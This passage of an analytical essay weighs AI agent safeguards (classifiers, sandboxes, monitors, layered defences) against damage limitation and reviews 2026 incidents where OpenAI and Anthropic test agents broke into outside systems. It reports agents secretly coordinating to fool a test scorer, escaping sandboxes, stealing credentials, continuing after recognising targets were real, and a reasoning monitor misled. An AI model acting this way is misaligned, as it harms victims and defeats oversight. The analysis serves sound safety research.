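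The test was too small to rule out a loss of accuracy that would matter to a company. For the check on retrieved notes, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points, or 26 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions, to a gain of 3.8 points. At that loss, if attackers targeted one question in 1,000 and the check always stopped them, the check would be worthwhile only if an attack did more harm than losing 26 correct answers. Bhowmik didn't test any attacks, so the study doesn't measure how much harm the defences would prevent.

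An earlier version of the study found that the check on retrieved notes reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that about two-thirds of this drop came from using a different language model in that part of the test. A company that compares a protected agent with an unprotected one should therefore use the same underlying model for both, or it may blame the safeguard for errors caused by a worse model.

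### The missing measure of damage

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose AgentDojo's undefended agent gets a sandbox that removes 90% of the damage from every attack but stops none of them. Expected damage falls by 90%, more than with the classifier or the tool filter. But the attack success rate stays at 45.7%, so the sandbox looks useless in a table of results. A company that chose safeguards from such a table would spend its money on preventing attacks, however valuable it was to limit their damage.

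AgentBouncer's results show that attack success rate can also be a poor measure of prevention. Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded did little harm by themselves. One only read a setting that records how much memory a computer reserves for use after a crash, but it counts the same as the theft of a password. The 37 attacks that the slower monitor stopped partway count as failed attacks, even though they did some damage. If each of those 37 did half its intended damage and every successful attack did all of it, the average damage would be about 39% of what the attackers intended, compared with an attack success rate of 33.8%.

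Some tests do measure part of the damage. In Anthropic's tests, a jailbreak counted as successful only if the answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of getting past the older classifiers made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who used either method would therefore have received worse help, which limits the damage in a way that the attack success rate does not show.

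Researchers testing agents could also record how much money left an account, how many customers' records an attacker copied, and how long the system took to restore. They would have to decide how to compare these losses, and the results would depend on the company. A stolen password that is worthless at one company may give access to every customer's account at another. But even a rough scale would let researchers compare a classifier with a sandbox, which they cannot do with an attack success rate.

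Agents themselves also lack many of the tools for limiting damage. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with operating systems, which have had decades to develop protections, and found that agents lacked 65 of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. The missing mechanisms include limits on how much of a resource a program can use, the ability to undo an unfinished series of changes, and records that the program can't alter. These would cap the damage, help to reverse it and show investigators what had happened.

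Existing sandboxes and requests for approval restrict the agent as a whole, but they don't separate its parts. A sandbox might keep an agent out of the company's payroll system without stopping an instruction in one downloaded file from affecting everything else the agent can reach. The count of 65 doesn't show how much harm the missing protections would prevent. A company can also supply some of them from outside, such as by keeping backups that the agent can't change.

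### Layers that fail together

Companies often combine safeguards because none is perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up. A second safeguard therefore helps to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses.

On AgentDojo, the tool filter lets 6.5% of attacks succeed, and the classifier lets through about 17% of the attacks that would succeed with no defence. If the two fail independently, only about 1.1% of attacks would succeed against both, but if every attack that gets past the tool filter also gets past the classifier, the rate stays at 6.5%. Suppose that adding the classifier still lowers benign task completion by 25 percentage points and that attackers target one task in 1,000. The classifier is then worth adding under independent failure only if a successful attack does more harm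 than losing about 4,600 completed tasks, and it is never worth adding if the two fail together.

Joos and Pradel's results show how much the failures can overlap. The table gives the attack success rate for each way of introducing an attack:

| Source of the attack | Classifier on the request | Comparison with a plan | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the task | 50.6% | 34.1% | 12.9% |
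| Malicious tool | 100% | 100% | 7.1% |
| Harmful script on the computer | 87.1% | 100% | 15.3% |
| Harmful code in the project | 98.8% | 100% | 7.1% |

The classifier and the plan might work well together against attacks that put instructions in the task. If the two failed independently, only about 18% of those attacks would succeed. But using both would still give no protection from malicious tools, because neither can monitor what a tool does while it runs. AgentBouncer can, so adding it to either one would help far more than combining the classifier and the plan.

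A second safeguard can reduce protection if it relies on the first one's output. Shavit tried to detect stolen accounts by looking for changes in how someone used an agent, then added the score from the check on the agent's actions. Detection of account takeovers fell from 24.2% to 19.5%, with false alarms held at 5%. The score measures whether an action fits the current request, and the agent's actions also fit a thief's requests. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and their separate classifier detected different signs of harm and worked better together than either did alone.

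The overhead of layered defences is more predictable than their benefit. In Bhowmik's test, the two defences that used a language model added 1.5% and 3.0% more tokens separately, and 4.5% together. A company that keeps adding similar classifiers can therefore take on the full overhead of each while gaining less and less protection from it. It may do better to spend the money on limiting damage, since an agent without access to the customer database can't leak it, however many classifiers miss an attack.

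## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about safeguards

Laboratory tests of safeguards rarely include the staff who have to act on an alarm or the outsiders who are harmed if nobody does. Both groups mattered in three incidents in 2026 in which agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Here the harm is the unauthorised access itself, so only measures that stop an agent before it gets in count as prevention.

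### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. In an August technical report, OpenAI explains that it was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

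The agents were supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Removing the 198 tasks would have been a cheap way to make the attack less likely, though OpenAI would also have lost any that were merely very hard.

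The sandbox wasn't OpenAI's only safeguard. Its staff and monitoring software noticed signs of trouble several times:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the messages in early July |
| 27 June | Unusual activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
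| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | More unusual activity | Staff stopped the test and linked the agents to the attack on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, so another alert would have helped only if they had responded differently. OpenAI also expanded this monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

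The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's data sets, stole passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did nothing to limit this damage while it was happening. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Many of the agents' runs also ended on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, so it is unclear how much further the attack would have gone without Hugging Face's response.

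METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI responded to the attack or what it planned to change, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's tests without a working barrier

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

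Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in its products. The only remaining barrier was supposed to be a closed connection, but nobody had checked that the connection was closed.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

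| Model | Harm | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and user data from a company and deleted records | Not reported; the model continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered one victim's database | A public software library removed the program after about an hour |
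| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

The software library limited the damage without help from Anthropic. Fifteen systems ran the program in about an hour. At that rate, 360 would have run it in a full day, although the rate might well have fallen. The research model stopped the attack on its own, but that is much less reassuring, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from various points in the incident.

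In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better alignment can therefore make this kind of harm much less likely, but 30% is still far too high to go without a barrier. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed.

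Anthropic also tested whether its monitors and filters would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new monitor, which blocks actions before they happen, reliably caught them. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the classifier it uses for coding agents would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the targets were simulated.

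### The Medicare portal

In the third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending, not taking a cybersecurity test, when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the main barrier left was the portal's own security.

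The agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal didn't contain personal or financial data about individuals. Keeping such data elsewhere probably did the most to limit the damage, and it worked even though nobody noticed the break-in.

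OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and another 30 to report it, and attributed the reporting delay to checking the facts. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the break-in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

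OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw it the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 35 days after OpenAI discovered the incident. Until the agency knew, it had no reason to repair the weakness, and someone else could have used it. An early warning would have cost OpenAI very little, but most of the benefit would have gone to the agency and the public.

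### Detection delay and the extent of harm

Slow detection might be expected to go with greater harm, but the incidents don't follow that pattern.

| Incident | Time until the developer knew | Did the victim notice first? | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Yes | Stolen passwords, keys and private code |
| Anthropic's first three | Up to about 3 months | No, at the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July | Stolen passwords and data, deleted records, a harmful program on 15 systems |
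| Anthropic's fourth | About 7 months | Not reported | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | No | Access to non-public files |

The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most extensive, yet the developer identified it fastest. A large attack is easier to notice, and Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI made the connection. The severity of the harm may have shortened the delay, so this case doesn't show that quick detection is useless.

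In every case, the agents had also stopped long before the developer knew what they had done. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Finding a run within an hour could have prevented most of the harm, but finding it after 60 days instead of 90 would not have changed anything the agent did. IBM's comparison of breaches lasting less than 200 days with longer ones is therefore a poor guide to the value of monitoring agents like these.

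A delay of months can still increase the harm if someone else uses a stolen password or an unrepaired weakness. None of the companies or investigators reports whether this happened. They also don't express the harm in money, and only OpenAI gives a detailed timeline of what its agents took. Nobody can therefore calculate from these cases how much harm each day of delay added.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July. Within half an hour they had shared working passwords or keys with each other, but they didn't take the source code until almost two days later. A monitor that stopped them on 9 or 10 July would have prevented the break-in, and even one that stopped them an hour after it began might have prevented the theft of the source code, though it would have been too late to protect the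 first passwords.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. A pause prevents harm while it lasts, but the risk returns afterwards unless the company has changed something in the meantime.

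Most of the other changes also aimed mainly at prevention:

| Response | Company | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing tests and training | Both | Prevention |
| Stricter isolation of agents | Both | Mainly prevention |
| Training models to respect limits | Both | Prevention |
| Requiring outside testers to check that tasks are solvable and state what is off limits | Anthropic | Prevention |
| Blocking dangerous actions before they happen | Anthropic | Prevention |
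| Alerting staff who can stop a run | OpenAI | Both, depending on timing |
| Reviewing more transcripts afterwards | Anthropic | Damage limitation |
| Clearer rules for handling incidents and notifying victims | OpenAI | Mainly damage limitation |

Some of the isolation would also limit damage. OpenAI is adding separate barriers around individual agents and around the wider network, so an agent that gets past the first barrier should still be inside the second.

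OpenAI wants its monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The pause rule addresses the mistake of 27 June better than extra monitoring would, because staff had an alert then but no obligation to stop. The rule could also interrupt a lot of harmless research, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how often.

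In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run, should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A company could cover all three with preventive measures alone and still do little to help victims after a break-in.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer, before Anthropic knew about any of the incidents. Its measures included blocking outgoing internet traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems. But Anthropic says the effort failed to cover tests run by outside companies, where all four incidents happened. A company can spend heavily on security and still leave an important gap if it overlooks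 one place where its models run.

Neither company's account of its response gives a total cost. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, moving 150 of them for three months would cost about $19m, plus the value of the products they didn't build. The pauses could have cost more if they delayed a major model. The clearest figure is for the investigation, in which METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

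These responses don't prove that the companies had spent too little before. The best evidence of underspending is that some of the missing safeguards were cheap. Anthropic says that checking the internet connection before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem. Suppose such a check costs $500 and removes a 1% chance of a break-in that would do $1m of harm. It prevents $10,000 of harm on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. Everyone can see which check was missing after an incident, but if a company has 100 possible checks and can't tell in advance which one matters, it has to spend $50,000 to prevent the same $10,000 of harm.

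Australia's government also responded with a review of the break-ins, which made 18 recommendations in November, including a new criminal offence. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the offence would apply when a company develops a model that does harm and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Like a negligence rule, the offence would encourage damage limitation only if courts also judged companies' efforts to limit damage.

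### Incidents that never become public

Public incidents are a small and unusual sample of what goes wrong. The public learned of OpenAI's trouble on 5 July only because a more serious attack followed. Anthropic says its monitors found other sandbox faults that models had used without compromising anything outside, but it doesn't say how many. If a company's safeguards stop 99 of 100 dangerous runs, outsiders may hear only about the one that got through. The company would then look less safe than one that stopped 90 and never noticed the other 10, because the second company would appear to have a perfect record.

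The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. The later search confirmed seven among about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 69 million. The wider search covered many kinds of work in which a model may never have had a chance to reach an outside system, so neither figure is a failure rate for the safeguards.

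Dates in incident databases can be misleading. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the break-ins it describes took place between April and July. Someone who counted incidents by entry date could mistake a wave of disclosures for a wave of new attacks.

A database of AI incidents may omit a lapse that nobody has linked to harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's use of its filters, which the company disclosed in a periodic risk report. The gap is evidence about how reliably Anthropic applied a safeguard, whether or not any of the chats did harm.

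Companies also choose much of what they disclose. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not answered when he asked how often its models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. That number would be more useful than another detailed account of a break-in, because it would also count failures that other safeguards contained. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned changes address the causes. But METR depends on companies' cooperation, and it acknowledged that the risk of discouraging future investigations had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

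Spending after an incident may follow publicity more than risk, but the two are hard to separate in these cases. OpenAI resumed its tests within two days of the 5 July incident, which was not public, but stopped all work on the research model after the attack on Hugging Face became public. By then, it had also learned that its agents had harmed another company, so a much stronger response was reasonable even without the publicity. Similarly, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, but it was also new evidence about a risk that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic's security effort in April shows that companies sometimes spend heavily before a public incident.

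Mandatory reporting could make the record more complete. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, Australia's government has accepted all the review's recommendations and plans to introduce a law in 2027. Companies would have to report misaligned behaviour by their models as well as cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents. Reports of misaligned behaviour could include failures that a sandbox or monitor contained, which would help outsiders judge how often these safeguards work. The reports would still leave out anything the companies failed to detect.
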